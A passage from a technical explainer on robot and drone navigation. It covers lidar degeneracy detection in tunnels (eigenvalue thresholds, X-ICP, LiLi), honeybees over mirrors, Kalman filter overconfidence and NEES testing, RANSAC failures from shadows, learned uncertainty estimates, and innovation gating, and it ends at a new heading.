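The position is wrong too. On a smooth wall, the nearest map point lies right beside each scan point wherever the scanner is, so the residuals contain no trace of forward movement and the solution stays within a centimetre or two of the starting guess. Take a robot that drives at 0.5 m/s, scans ten times a second and starts every match from a guess of no movement. After a minute it has covered 30 metres and its estimate has hardly left the start. If the software treats the errors of the 600 scans as independent, its stated uncertainty is 0.0126 × √600, or 31 cm. (Overconfidence has other sources as well, but this one comes straight from the surroundings.)

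The same stalling occurs in real recordings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Degenerate in Whose Frame?*, 2026) aligned pairs of scans taken about a second apart in tunnels and a corridor, starting from a guess of no movement. The median true displacement was 0.85 metres, but the median estimate was 0.03 metres. In a hydropower spillway tunnel, Zhang moved a laser scanner 40 metres on a cart past wall markers placed every 2 metres. FAST-LIO2 and DLIO, two established systems that combine a laser scanner with inertial sensors, finished with errors of 36 and 39 metres along the tunnel. Zhang's system, which adds a camera, overshot by 3.5 metres.

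### Thresholds and solution remapping

In 2016 Zhang, Kaess and Singh proposed a method for detecting degeneracy that researchers still use as the standard of comparison. It is based on the size of a small disturbance to the constraints in some direction, divided by how far the solution moves in response. A low ratio means that a small disturbance moves the solution a long way. In practice, the test is to check the eigenvalues of JᵀJ.

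1. Compute the six eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
2. Mark every direction whose eigenvalue lies below a chosen threshold as degenerate.
3. Solve the matching problem as usual.
4. Keep the solution in the strong directions, and in the weak ones keep the prediction from before the match.

The last step, solution remapping, computes x₀ + P(x − x₀), where x₀ is the prediction, x is the solver's answer and P is the projection onto the strong directions. In the tunnel example, the eigenvalues are 500, 500 and 2.5. A threshold of 120, which Tuna and colleagues used in most of their tests, marks the direction along the tunnel as degenerate. The robot's forward position then comes from its wheels, legs or inertial unit, and the scan can no longer pull the estimate towards zero movement. Remapping keeps out bad information but, as Kim and colleagues point out, supplies no good information to replace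 it. If the forward position comes from the wheels and they slip, the estimate will be wrong.

Choosing the threshold is hard because the eigenvalue grows with the number of points. At 48,000 points, the false eigenvalue in the example reaches the threshold of 120, and the test wrongly classifies the tunnel as well constrained. Suppose a smaller scan includes a niche with 40 points on a surface that faces along the tunnel. Those points add a real eigenvalue of 40, enough to fix the forward position to about 3 mm, but the threshold discards them. A smooth tunnel with 16,000 points has the same eigenvalue of 40 from noise alone, so no threshold on the eigenvalue can separate the two cases.

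Tuna and colleagues sent a walking robot through the same Swiss mine with two different scanners. The 2016 method detected degeneracy in the tunnel with a 16-beam scanner, though not always correctly. It missed the degeneracy with a 128-beam scanner, which the researchers attribute to the larger eigenvalues of a denser scan. Despite the miss, the robot finished the route without substantial drift.

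They also object that one threshold cannot serve for both rotation and translation, because the rotational entries of JᵀJ depend on how far away the points are and have units of square metres, while the translational entries have no units. They further object that remapping comes after the solution, so a badly determined direction may already have introduced errors into the well-determined ones.

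Newer systems still rely on eigenvalue thresholds. *DALIO* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the weak directions from the measurement before it enters the Kalman filter, which answers the objection about order. To save computing time, it also processes each scan in batches and stops when the smallest eigenvalue reaches the threshold. In the tunnel example, every thousand wall points adds 2.5 to that eigenvalue, so a dense enough scan of a smooth tunnel could reach the threshold because of noise.

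### X-ICP

X-ICP evaluates the contributions of individual points before adding them up. It splits JᵀJ into a rotational and a translational block, finds the three eigenvectors of each, and examines each of those six directions separately.

1. For every matched point, compute a contribution between 0 and 1. For a shift along the unit vector v it is the size of n·v, which is 1 for a surface facing along v and 0 for a surface parallel to it. For a rotation, p × n takes the place of n, scaled down if its length exceeds 1 so that distant points do not dominate.
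2. Discard contributions below cos 80°, or 0.17, as too small to tell from noise.
3. Add up what remains to get a combined total. Separately add up only the contributions above cos 45°, or 0.71, to get a strong total.
4. Class the direction as fully localizable if the combined total reaches 250 or the strong total reaches 180. Failing that, class it as partially localizable if the combined total reaches 180 or the strong total reaches 35. Otherwise class it as non-localizable.

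In a fully localizable direction, the solver works as usual. In a non-localizable direction, the software sets the update to zero, which keeps the prediction. In a partially localizable direction, it solves a smaller matching problem using only the most informative points and fixes the update to the result. The least-squares problem includes these fixed values as exact constraints at every iteration, so a weak direction cannot disturb the others.

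The filter in step 2 rejects nearly all of the noise behind the false eigenvalue. A point must contribute at least 0.17 to pass, which is about 3.5 times the typical error when normals lean by 0.05 radian. Roughly 50 of 100,000 wall points would pass, for a combined total near 10. The 40-point niche gives a strong total of 40, which makes the direction partially localizable, so X-ICP keeps the real information from the niche.

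The result depends on the filter suiting the sensor. If the normals were twice as noisy, about 8 percent of the points would pass, and a scan of 20,000 points in the same smooth tunnel would count as fully localizable. Tuna and colleagues adjusted for this by raising the cut-off to cos 60°, or 0.5, for the noisier 128-beam scanner, while keeping the other thresholds the same everywhere. They fairly describe X-ICP as working without environment-specific tuning, but it still needs tuning to the sensor.

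In the mine, the robot walked 522 metres over sharp rocks and rails, and its feet kept slipping on them, which made the prediction poor. The comparison with the 16-beam scanner included a 2019 variant by Hinduja, Ho and Kaess that sets the threshold from the ratio of the eigenvalues. It also included a simplified X-ICP that has no partial category and classifies the directions only at the first iteration.

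| Method | Error at the end (m) | Mean error along the route (m) | Error per 10 m travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ICP | 0.27 | 2.45 | 0.17 |
| Simplified X-ICP | 5.34 | 2.68 | 0.19 |
| 2016 eigenvalue threshold | 6.37 | 3.73 | 0.20 |
| 2019 ratio variant | 24.17 | 8.16 | 0.26 |

X-ICP's error at the end of the run makes it look more accurate than it was, because the robot returned towards its starting point and errors from the way out could partly cancel on the way back. Its average error was 2.45 metres. The simplified version did almost as badly at the end as the 2016 method, so much of X-ICP's advantage in final error came from using scarce information and rechecking at each iteration. The ratio variant declared too many directions degenerate and relied on motion estimates from the robot's slipping feet instead.

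### Tests of detectors in 2025 and 2026

Hulchuk and colleagues argue that the eigenvalue method goes wrong under noise because it keeps the matches between points fixed, although the points of a scan that slid along a tunnel would have new neighbours. Their detector, LiLi, aligns the scan, pushes it by a small shift and rotation about each axis in turn, and aligns it again with fresh matches. The push is just large enough to give a typical point a new nearest neighbour. If the scan returns to where it was, the surroundings determine its position, but if it stays displaced, the displacement is a degenerate direction. In the tunnel example, a scan pushed forwards would be matched to new map points with different errors in their normals, so no consistent force would pull it back, whereas the niche would pull it back.

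LiLi and the 2016 method were compared on five computer-generated surfaces, each with known freedom to slide or turn. Each detector was scored by moving copies of the scan along the directions it had marked as degenerate, then measuring the median distance between the copies and the true surface. If the marked directions are correct, the copies stay on the surface. Neighbouring points were 0.05 units apart.

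| Surface | No noise, LiLi | No noise, 2016 method | With noise, LiLi | With noise, 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.251 |
| Closed cylinder | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.209 |
| Sinusoidal cylinder | 0.030 | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.267 |
| Open cylinder | 0.037 | 0.382 | 0.126 | 0.263 |
| Rotating tunnel | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.069 |

The 2016 method handled the plane and the closed cylinder well without noise, but noise raised its error on both about sevenfold. On the open cylinder, it failed even with perfect data. The degenerate rotation there is about an axis that does not pass through the scanner, so the scanner's motion combines turning with sliding.

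Hulchuk and colleagues then drove a wheeled robot with a 128-beam scanner through a curved 260-metre tunnel and measured its true position with a surveying instrument. Wheel odometry supplied the motion in the directions a detector marked as degenerate. Without this substitution, the same localization system failed as soon as the robot entered. On a single pass, the position error was 0.37 metres with the 2016 method and 0.29 metres with LiLi. On a 430-metre round trip, LiLi finished with an error of 0.54 metres. The 2016 method missed the degeneracy at the cluttered entrance, so the software built a distorted map, which then hid the degeneracy from later checks. Two trials in one tunnel are a small sample, but the result agrees with the synthetic tests, in which noise and motions that combine turning with sliding caused errors in the eigenvalue method. Hulchuk and colleagues also warn that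 LiLi may falsely detect degeneracy in highly repetitive places.

The ranking of detectors from the mine does not hold in general. *DAMM-LOAM* (Chandna and Kaushal, 2025) lists results, some taken from an earlier paper, for a public recording of a robot zigzagging along a corridor. X-ICP had a mean position error of 0.94 metres and a maximum of 9.45 metres, compared with 0.22 and 0.67 metres for the 2016 method. Both had a mean error of 0.05 metres over short stretches, so X-ICP probably went badly wrong in one part of the run rather than drifting steadily. The paper's own system, which gives less weight to points that bear on poorly determined directions, had a mean error of 0.05 metres.

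### The choice of reference point, and whether thresholds carry over

Many detectors report six yes-or-no flags, one for each axis of movement and rotation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object that the flags depend on an arbitrary choice of which point on the robot the software uses to describe its motion, such as the scanner or the centre of the chassis.

One example is a round tunnel of radius 2.85 metres. If the reference point lies on the tunnel's axis, a roll around the axis is pure rotation. If the reference point lies a metre to one side, the same roll also moves that point sideways, so the degenerate motion now includes a translation. The directions flagged as degenerate change even though the robot, the tunnel and the scan are the same, with no noise or threshold involved. Moving the reference point changes H = JᵀJ to AᵀHA, where A depends on the offset between the old and new points.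 This keeps the number of zero eigenvalues but changes the size of the others, which are the ones a threshold acts on.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference point matters by recalculating 365 pairs of scans from four public recordings with different reference points. On nineteen real robots, the offset between scanner and chassis ranged from 3 to 55 cm. For most methods, the overall verdict on whether a scan was degenerate changed in at most 0.2 percent of cases with a 10 cm offset and at most 1 percent with a 50 cm offset. The position correction after remapping was less stable. Under the plain eigenvalue method, it differed by more than a millimetre in 44.5 percent of pairs at 10 cm and 69.5 percent at 50 cm. The median difference was 0.7 mm at 10 cm and 4 mm at 50 cm, but the largest was 0.87 metres. The effect is therefore small for most robots, with rare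 large errors. The study covers single corrections, so it does not show how the differences add up along a route.

Their remedy is to calculate, for each possible motion, the fraction of the total squared distance the points move that is at right angles to the surfaces, which is the part the residuals measure. This fraction lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the reference point, the unit of length or the number of points. For motion along the tunnel in the example, it is 2.5/1,000, or 0.0025, even with 100,000 points. This is below the threshold of 0.01 set by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, so the tunnel correctly counts as degenerate.

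The same example shows the ratio's limits. If the normals leaned by 0.1 radian, the ratio would rise to 0.01, putting a smooth tunnel at the threshold. The 40-point niche stands out among 1,000 wall points, but among 16,000 it gives a ratio of only 0.005, and the detector would discard it. X-ICP would keep it, because it counts informative points instead of measuring their share of the total.

Raw eigenvalue thresholds do not carry over reliably between sites. Tuna and colleagues had to raise theirs from 120 to 200 when they moved from the mine and a construction site to a city park. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this more systematically by moving thresholds between their four recordings and checking how many results stayed the same. In the worst case, agreement was 17 percent for plain eigenvalues and 6 percent for a method that rescales rotation against translation. With the new ratio,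 every result stayed the same in all sixteen comparisons, which shows that the detector is consistent but not that its results are correct.

They tested correctness on synthetic corridors, where the geometry determines the number of degenerate directions: one in a straight rectangular corridor, two in a round one and none at a right-angled corner. They generated scans with three levels of noise and three grid spacings. Any threshold between 0.0053 and 0.083 on the new ratio gave the right count in all nine combinations, and no other method had a single threshold that did. Plain eigenvalues failed in only one combination, the noisiest and coarsest, which had barely enough points to estimate normals.

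Dividing the largest eigenvalue by the smallest also removes the effect of point density. In the tunnel example, the ratio is 200 for any number of points. In *Environment-Adaptive Solid-State LiDAR-Inertial Odometry*, Zhang, Satirapod and colleagues (2026) prefer this ratio to raw eigenvalues because it is less sensitive to noise and point density. However, the 2019 variant was too conservative in the mine, which suggests that a ratio can still be a poor guide at a particular site.

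### Honeybees over a mirror

Honeybees offer a controlled test outside engineering because an experimenter can remove visual information without altering the bee or its eyes. A bee flying at speed v and height h sees the ground below move past at v/h radians per second, which biologists call optic flow. At 1 m/s and 25 cm above the ground, the flow is 4 radians per second. Serres, Morice and colleagues (2021) propose that bees adjust their height to keep the flow at a set value, which they seem to learn in training. If the ground appears to move too slowly, the bee descends until the flow returns to that value.

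In 1963 Herbert Heran and Martin Lindauer trained bees to fly across a lake. *Honeybees flying over a mirror crash irremediably*, a conference abstract on a later study, reports that the bees crossed when ripples or a floating bridge gave them something to see. According to Aix-Marseille University, when the water was mirror-smooth they flew lower and lower until they touched the surface.

Serres, Morice and colleagues (2021), in *An innovative optical context to make honeybees crash repeatedly*, used mirrors to imitate the lake's reflective surface, and published the study in *Biology Letters* in 2022. Their tunnel was 220 cm long, with mirrors on the floor and ceiling that could be covered to look like ordinary walls. With both mirrors covered, the bees flew to a sweet reward at a nearly constant height, ScienceAlert reported, and they also crossed easily with only the ceiling mirror exposed.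 When the floor mirror was exposed, the bees lost optic flow from below and crashed onto the floor. The ceiling result rules out the simple explanation that mirrors confuse bees.

The proposed control rule explains why the bees descended instead of holding their height. A mirror removes the nearby texture, so the flow from below drops. Under the rule, a bee takes low flow as a sign that it is too high and descends, but descending over a mirror does not bring the texture back. The bee, like the laser scanner in a smooth tunnel, does not detect that information is missing, and it responds as if the low flow were a valid measurement.

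Bees do have another visual cue, the splay angle, which is the slant at which lines running along the ground appear to them. Berger Dauxère, Montagne and Serres (2023), in *Honeybees Use Multiple Invariants to Control Their Altitude*, gave bees in a tunnel conflicting information from changes in optical speed and splay angle. The bees relied mainly on optical speed. When optical speed was harder to detect, they used the splay angle, unless a collision seemed imminent.

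## Overconfidence: when the stated uncertainty is too small

When the environment stops providing information about a quantity, the estimate of it will eventually become wrong. This need not cause harm if the stated uncertainty grows with the error, because the software can then rely more on other sensors, or the machine can stop. The error is dangerous when it grows while the stated uncertainty stays small.

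### Consistency and how to test it

An estimator is consistent if its errors average zero and their actual covariance equals the one it reports, according to the definition in *Consistency Analysis and Improvement of Vision-aided Inertial Navigation* (Hesch, Kottas and colleagues, 2014). The definition in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis) also allows errors smaller than the reported covariance implies, so it counts an overcautious filter as consistent. An overconfident filter is inconsistent under both definitions.

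An estimate can be wrong, it can be uncertain, and its stated uncertainty can itself be wrong. If a drone's position estimate is off by 2 metres and its stated uncertainty is also 2 metres, the software has the information it needs to keep the drone away from walls. If the stated uncertainty is 3 centimetres, the estimate is overconfident as well as wrong. A position estimate that is correct to a centimetre but has a stated uncertainty of 2 metres is uncertain without being wrong, and may keep the drone out of a doorway it could fly through.

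The usual test is the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the vector of errors and P is the stated covariance matrix. For a single quantity, it is e²/P. If the estimator is consistent, the NEES averages n, the number of estimated quantities. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a line whose estimated position is off by 2 cm. With a stated variance of 4 cm², the NEES is 1, as it should be on average. With a stated variance of 4 mm², it is 100. A benchmark that compares only position errors would rate the two estimates as equal.

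With several quantities, the test also checks whether the stated uncertainty is large in the right direction. Suppose a robot's position estimate in a tunnel is off by 10 cm lengthwise and 1 cm sideways. If its stated uncertainties are also 10 cm lengthwise and 1 cm sideways, the NEES is 1 + 1 = 2, the expected value for two quantities. If the software swaps the two uncertainties, the NEES is 100 + 0.01 = 100.01.

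One reading is weak evidence, because even a consistent estimator sometimes makes a large error. For three quantities, 95 percent of readings should fall between 0.22 and 9.35. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), a paper on walking robots, uses these limits. Testers average over many runs to narrow the range. For 100 independent runs, the average should lie between about 2.5 and 3.5. The test requires knowing the true state, so a machine cannot run it on itself in the field.

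### Heading information from nowhere

The extended Kalman filter can become overconfident even when every sensor works and the surroundings are full of features. In a simple case that Julier and Uhlmann found in 2001, a stationary robot repeatedly measures the position of a new landmark relative to itself. These measurements contain no information about the robot's heading on the map, but the filter's stated uncertainty about that heading still shrinks.

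Huang and colleagues traced the cause to the straight-line approximations in the filter. They studied simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out its own place on it. If the robot and the whole map turned together, every relative measurement would stay the same, so the absolute heading is unobservable. But the filter recalculates the slopes of its straight lines at each new estimate, and slopes from different estimates are slightly inconsistent with each other.

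If a filter revises its estimate of a landmark's distance after one reading, the next reading can seem to provide information about the robot's heading. For example, a robot might face a landmark about 10 metres ahead. If its heading changes by a small angle φ, the landmark appears to move sideways by its distance times φ. With an estimated distance of 10 metres, the filter treats the first reading as a measurement of y − 10φ, where y is the landmark's sideways position on the map. It then corrects the distance to 10.5 metres and treats the second reading as a measurement of y − 10.5φ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.5φ, so the filter treats the heading as measurable. If each reading has 10 cm of noise, the calculated uncertainty in the heading is 0.1 × √2 / 0.5, or 0.28 radian (16 degrees). That is very little information, but the correct amount is zero, and a moving robot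 constantly meets new landmarks.

Huang and colleagues proved that this happens in general. A robot and one landmark on a flat map have three unobservable directions: a shift of everything along either axis, and a rotation of everything. In the filter's linearized model, only the two shifts are unobservable. Assigning a larger variance to the measurements does not make the rotation unobservable again. In the illustration, ten times the noise would make the calculated heading accuracy ten times worse, but the filter would still gain heading information that the measurements do not contain.

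Huang and colleagues' remedy was to calculate the slopes from the first estimate of each landmark and the robot's predicted positions, and never to replace these values with later ones. This makes the slopes less accurate but consistent with one another. In 100 simulated runs of ten laps each, the NEES for the robot's position and heading averaged 12.79 with the standard filter and 3.68 with the modified one, where 3 is expected. The typical position error also fell, from 0.98 to 0.70 metres. The simulations used more sensor noise than most real robots have, to make the effect easier to see.

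Hesch and colleagues found the same flaw in systems that combine a camera with inertial sensors, as many drones do. Gravity makes roll and pitch observable, but heading and the three position coordinates remain unobservable. The standard filter's model wrongly treats heading as observable. In one experiment, a quadrotor carried the sensors along a 50-metre indoor path. No sensor measured absolute heading, so the heading uncertainty should have grown. Instead, the standard filter's heading bound, set at three times its stated standard deviation, shrank to 0.87 degrees, while the actual error at the end was 5.13 degrees. That is a NEES of about 310 for a single quantity. A filter modified to keep heading unobservable had a bound of 1.13 degrees and an error of 1.32 degrees, so it was still somewhat overconfident. The final position errors were similar, at 19 cm for the standard filter and 16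 cm for the modified one, despite the large difference in heading error.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *T-ESKF* (2025), for instance, changes the variables used to express the filter's errors so that the unobservable directions no longer depend on the current estimate.

### Errors with a common cause

Overconfidence also arises when software treats measurements that share an error as independent. Suppose a drone's camera tracks 100 points on the ground, and each track gives the drone's speed with a typical error of 0.3 m/s. If the errors are independent, the average of the 100 speeds has a typical error of 0.3/√100, or 0.03 m/s. But an incorrect height or a camera pointing slightly off its assumed direction distorts every track in the same way, and averaging does not reduce that shared error.

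If each track has a typical error σ and any two errors have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n tracks is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. For 100 tracks with σ = 0.3 m/s and ρ = 0.5, the typical error of the average is 0.21 m/s, seven times the stated 0.03 m/s. The 100 tracks contain about as much information as two independent ones. Tracking 1,000 points would leave the true error at 0.21 m/s but lower the stated error to less than 0.01 m/s.

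Rønning and colleagues measured the discrepancy between stated and actual error in four widely used filters based on laser scanners, three of which also use inertial sensors. One of them, FAST-LIO2, matched about 5,700 points per scan on one recording and assigned each a typical error of about 3 cm. If the points are counted as independent, the position should be accurate to 0.7 mm along each axis, but the actual error was about 6 cm.

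On twelve outdoor recordings with plenty of distinct shapes, the filters' typical errors were roughly 24 to 2,600 times what their stated uncertainties implied. A region that should contain the true position 90 percent of the time almost never did. On 55 recordings from places chosen for their poor geometry, the filters' average errors were 5 metres or more in 21 to 43 recordings. The worst case was in an urban tunnel, where a filter's stated uncertainty was centimetres while its error reached kilometres.

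The overconfidence was just as severe where the geometry was good, so the false information that noisy tunnel walls create cannot explain most of it. Rønning and colleagues found that the stated uncertainty depended almost entirely on the number of matched points, the directions of their surfaces and the preset noise value. It did not depend on how badly a scan fitted the map.

Rønning and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence by assuming that all the points in a scan share one unknown offset. For a single update, this closed only about a seventh of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Closing the whole gap required assuming an offset of 1.1 metres per scan, although the scans differed from the map by only about 4 mm. They conclude that the shared error builds up in the map. The software makes the map from earlier scans and treats it as exact, so a new scan can agree closely with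 a map that has drifted along with the robot. If they are right, the filter would need to account for the map's uncertainty as well as the error shared within each scan.

Changing the preset noise does not always fix overconfidence either. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulated system that tracks drones with mobile-network signals had an average NEES of 23.29, when the expected value was 4. No single noise setting made the filter consistent, partly because its model left out correlations between the errors.

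Overconfidence can sometimes be detected without knowing the true position. Rønning and colleagues compare two estimators by squaring the difference between their positions and dividing by the sum of their stated variances. If the positions keep differing by 2 cm and the stated variances are 1 and 4 mm², the result is 400/5 = 80, which is too large to be chance. At least one estimator must be overconfident, unless their errors tend to go in opposite directions. Agreement proves much less, because an error they share cancels out of the difference.

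### When the largest group of points is wrong

RANSAC, the step that discarded bad matches on Ingenuity, keeps the largest group of points that fit the same motion. The correct points do not have to be a majority, as long as the bad ones move in different ways. It fails when the largest such group is not on the ground.

Ingenuity's shadow is a useful thought experiment. According to Delaune, the software masked out the landing legs but used RANSAC to remove features on the shadow. This relies on ground features outnumbering shadow features. In level flight, the shadow crosses the ground at the same speed as the helicopter, so it stays at almost the same place in the image, and points on its outline indicate a speed of zero.

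Suppose the helicopter flies at 2 m/s and the shadow supplies 15 points. Over pebbles that supply 200 points, RANSAC discards the shadow. Over sand that supplies only 8, it discards the ground, because the shadow's motion fits more points. A random sample of four points is also more likely to come entirely from the shadow (15 percent of the time) than entirely from the ground (less than 1 percent). The filter then receives a speed of zero, which is wrong by 2 m/s. If each track has a typical error of 0.3 m/s and the software treats the errors as independent, the stated uncertainty is 0.08 m/s. The 15 points also agree well with one another, so a check on how closely they fit would not detect the error.

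Nothing in JPL's public accounts indicates that this happened on Mars. Telemetry from Flight 72 recorded too few features, rather than many wrong ones. From high up, the shadow would also have been too small to supply many points. The rotor was 1.2 metres across, so its shadow would span at most 28 pixels from a height of 12 metres. From 5 metres it could span 67, so the shadow could supply more of the points as the helicopter came down to land.

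Drifting dust could have a similar effect. If a layer of dust blows past just above bare ground at 3 m/s and supplies most of the trackable points, a hovering drone will appear to move at 3 m/s in the opposite direction. *OTPL-VIO* (2026), which describes a system that tracks lines as well as points, lists scenes dominated by large moving objects as a remaining difficulty.

### Is a confident wrong estimate worse than none?

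The harm from overconfidence is easiest to see when a machine has a second source of information. Suppose the vision estimate of speed is wrong by 2 m/s and has a stated uncertainty of 0.03 m/s. The inertial estimate is exactly right and has a stated uncertainty of 0.2 m/s. A Kalman filter weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so vision receives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0009), or 97.8 percent of the weight. The combined estimate is wrong by 1.96 m/s and has a stated uncertainty of just under 0.03 m/s.

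Without vision, the error would have been zero. With a stated uncertainty of 2 m/s, vision would have received 1 percent of the weight and caused an error of 0.02 m/s. Raising the stated uncertainty to 0.21 m/s to allow for correlation between the tracks would still have left an error of about 0.95 m/s.

Such cases support the claim that a confident wrong estimate is worse than no estimate at all. The argument has four premises:

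1. The smaller the stated uncertainty of an estimate, the more it influences what the machine does.
2. Without the estimate, the machine would have something better to use or to do, such as relying on another sensor or stopping.
3. If the estimate were missing, the machine would switch to that alternative.
4. A small stated uncertainty prevents the switch.

A Kalman filter satisfies the first premise by design. Many control systems do not, because they use only the estimated value, so even a large stated uncertainty would not protect the machine. The third and fourth premises depend on how engineers have programmed the machine to respond to a missing or poor estimate. The second premise matters most. It is usually true for a slow rover, which can nearly always stop. A helicopter in the air cannot stop, and it may have no other sensor that measures sideways speed.

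Without a visual estimate, Ingenuity had to fly on its inertial sensors. Delaune's slides show that the flight computer would keep integrating the inertial readings if the navigation processor failed, and that the helicopter responded to every fault by landing at once. Flight 71's emergency landing, at five times the sideways speed limit, shows how poor this alternative could be.

Inertial sensing is a good substitute for a few seconds, but its errors grow with time. *LBDU-VIO* (2026) describes a system that tries to slow this growth when vision is unreliable by using a neural network to predict how the sensors' biases change. With the constant one-degree tilt error from the earlier Mars example, the speed error grows by 0.065 m/s every second. It would take 31 seconds to reach 2 m/s, so a visual estimate that is wrong by 2 m/s is worse than none during a 12-second descent. But the inertial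 error would exceed 0.3 m/s in less than five seconds, so a visual estimate that is wrong by 0.3 m/s would be better than none for most of the descent, even with a stated uncertainty of 0.03 m/s.

This comparison somewhat understates the harm a bad visual estimate can do. A filter also uses the camera to correct tilt and sensor biases, so a false speed can spoil the values that inertial navigation needs later. The controls may also tilt the helicopter further and further to gain speed if the shadow keeps the estimated speed at zero when it should be moving forward.

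A wrong estimate is therefore only sometimes worse than none, depending on how large its error is and how quickly the alternative deteriorates. It is safer to claim only that a wrong estimate does less harm on average when its stated uncertainty matches its error, provided the software uses that uncertainty properly.

### Learning the uncertainty from data

Most visual navigation systems set the uncertainty of their measurements in advance. *MAC-I²* (Fei, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that VINS-Mono, a widely used system, assigns every feature an error of 1.5 pixels. A feature on gravel therefore gets the same weight as a faint mark on sand. Recent systems instead train a neural network to predict the uncertainty of each match from the images.

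*MAC-VO* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of cameras mounted side by side and a network trained to predict the variance of the error in each pixel match. The training images are synthetic, so the true movement of every pixel is known. In one dimension, the network's penalty for a match is e²/s + ln s, where e is the actual error and s is the predicted variance. For an error of 3 pixels, the penalty is 9 if the predicted variance is 1, 3.2 if it is 9, and 4.7 if it is 100. The penalty is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so training discourages both overconfidence and excessive caution.

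The software then converts the pixel uncertainties into a covariance in metres for each point in space. It discards points whose uncertainty exceeds 1.5 times the median for the current image and weights the rest by their covariances when it calculates the camera's motion.

Qiu and colleagues tested the system on seven difficult simulated sequences. Its average error was 1.4 cm per image, compared with 3.7 cm for DROID-SLAM, an established learned system. On a simulated lunar surface, the test closest to bare ground, its error was 0.85 cm, 82 percent lower than DROID-SLAM's 4.85 cm. DROID-SLAM was more accurate on three of the other sequences, in one case by a factor of 15. The weighting contributed most of the benefit. When they gave all points equal weight, the average error rose to 6.8 cm, whereas choosing points at random raised it only to 1.9 cm.

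Weights can improve accuracy even if they are all too large or too small by the same factor, so greater accuracy does not prove that the stated uncertainties are correct. To test the uncertainties directly, Fei and colleagues grouped motion estimates from real drone recordings by predicted uncertainty. The average error in each group closely matched the prediction, although the visual network had been trained only on synthetic images.

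Predicting the uncertainty of inertial sensors was harder. The network tended to be overconfident on recordings it had not been trained on. Fei and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by setting aside part of the training data and using it only to adjust the uncertainties. A network usually makes smaller errors on data it has learned from, so those errors are a poor guide to its errors on new data. Neural classifiers can be overconfident for related reasons.

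Their results also show that a better uncertainty estimate for one sensor can make the combined estimate worse. With crude fixed uncertainties for both the camera and inertial sensors, the average speed error at start-up was 0.021 m/s. With learned uncertainties for both, it was 0.018 m/s. When only the inertial uncertainty was learned, the error rose to 0.053 m/s, because a filter weights each sensor by its uncertainty relative to the other's.

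The full method needs inertial training data, which are not always available. Fei and colleagues used learned uncertainty for vision alone on a set of large-scale recordings with moving objects. The system found its initial speed and the direction of gravity accurately enough in 80 percent of attempts, compared with 56 percent for the best competitor and 8 percent for VINS-Mono.

Low texture remains difficult for learned systems. *OTPL-VIO* shows that a neural network can still find many points in such scenes, but that matching them between two cameras is often unreliable, so a high feature count does not mean the system is safe. Many networks are trained without true distances, by checking how well their estimates reconstruct one image from another. *CoProU-VO* (2025) explains that this training signal is weak over bare surfaces because even a large error in distance hardly changes the reconstructed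 image. Training on synthetic data with known motion, as Qiu and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but only to the extent that the synthetic scenes resemble the real ones.

*MomentBA* (2026) takes the uncertainty from the matching process, without an additional network. The software compares a patch with many nearby positions in the next image and measures how widely the good matches spread in each direction. On a straight sand ripple, for example, the good matches would spread along the crest, so the uncertainty would be large in that direction and small across it. The method improved accuracy on real drone recordings and difficult simulated ones.

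Learned uncertainties alone do not solve the problems of shared errors and false majorities. *MAC-VO* compares each point with the median of the same image, so if all the points are poor, most of them still pass the filter. Qiu and colleagues report that the filter removed every candidate point on a moving vehicle in one street scene, but the rest of that image supplied better points. *MAC-I²* calculates the uncertainty of the camera's motion by adding up the information from all the points as if their errors were independent. The calculated uncertainty matched the actual errors in the drone recordings, but it could be too small over sand, where one cause may spoil many matches at once.

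Computing power is another obstacle for small aircraft. The original version of *MAC-VO* processed about two images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a faster, less accurate version processed about ten. Ingenuity's tracker processed 30 images a second on a phone processor.

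## Faulty sensor or unexpected terrain: the problem of rejecting measurements

The stated uncertainty also affects which measurements a filter uses. Most navigation software has an innovation gate, a test that discards a measurement too far from what the estimator predicted. The gate keeps readings from a broken sensor out of the estimate, but it can also reject correct readings when the estimate is wrong. A lunar lander crashed for this reason in April 2023.

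### How an innovation gate works

The measurement and the prediction are both uncertain, so the filter expects the innovation, z − x⁻, to have a variance of P⁻ + R. The gate computes

d² = (z − x⁻)² / (P⁻ + R)

and discards the measurement if d² exceeds a limit. Here d is the size of the innovation in standard deviations. A limit of 9 discards anything more than three standard deviations away, which costs 0.27 percent of good readings if the errors follow a normal distribution. A limit of 4, or two standard deviations, costs about 4.6 percent.

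Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, give the general form for several measurements at once as rᵀW⁻¹r, where r is the vector of innovations and W is their covariance matrix. If the model is correct and the errors are normally distributed, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution, so designers can set the limit by choosing what share of good readings they are willing to reject.

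In the earlier example of a robot on a line, the filter predicted 2.0 metres and the sensor read 5.0. The prediction had a variance of 1.26 and the measurement 0.04, so d² is 9/1.30, or 6.9, which puts the reading 2.6 standard deviations from the prediction. The filter would have discarded the reading with a gate at two standard deviations and accepted it with a gate at three. If the filter had assigned its prediction a variance of 0.04, the same reading would have been more than ten standard deviations away. An overconfident filter therefore tends to discard the measurements that could correct its estimate.

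Designers need gates because sensors sometimes produce wild readings. Carpenter and D'Souza consider gating essential for extended Kalman filters even when sensor noise behaves exactly as assumed, because the filter's straight-line approximations hold only near the current estimate and a large innovation can push the estimate outside that range. They also recommend giving each type of sensor a setting that operators can change by command: "accept" applies the test, "inhibit" discards every reading, and "force" uses every reading regardless of the test result.

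### A street light under a drone

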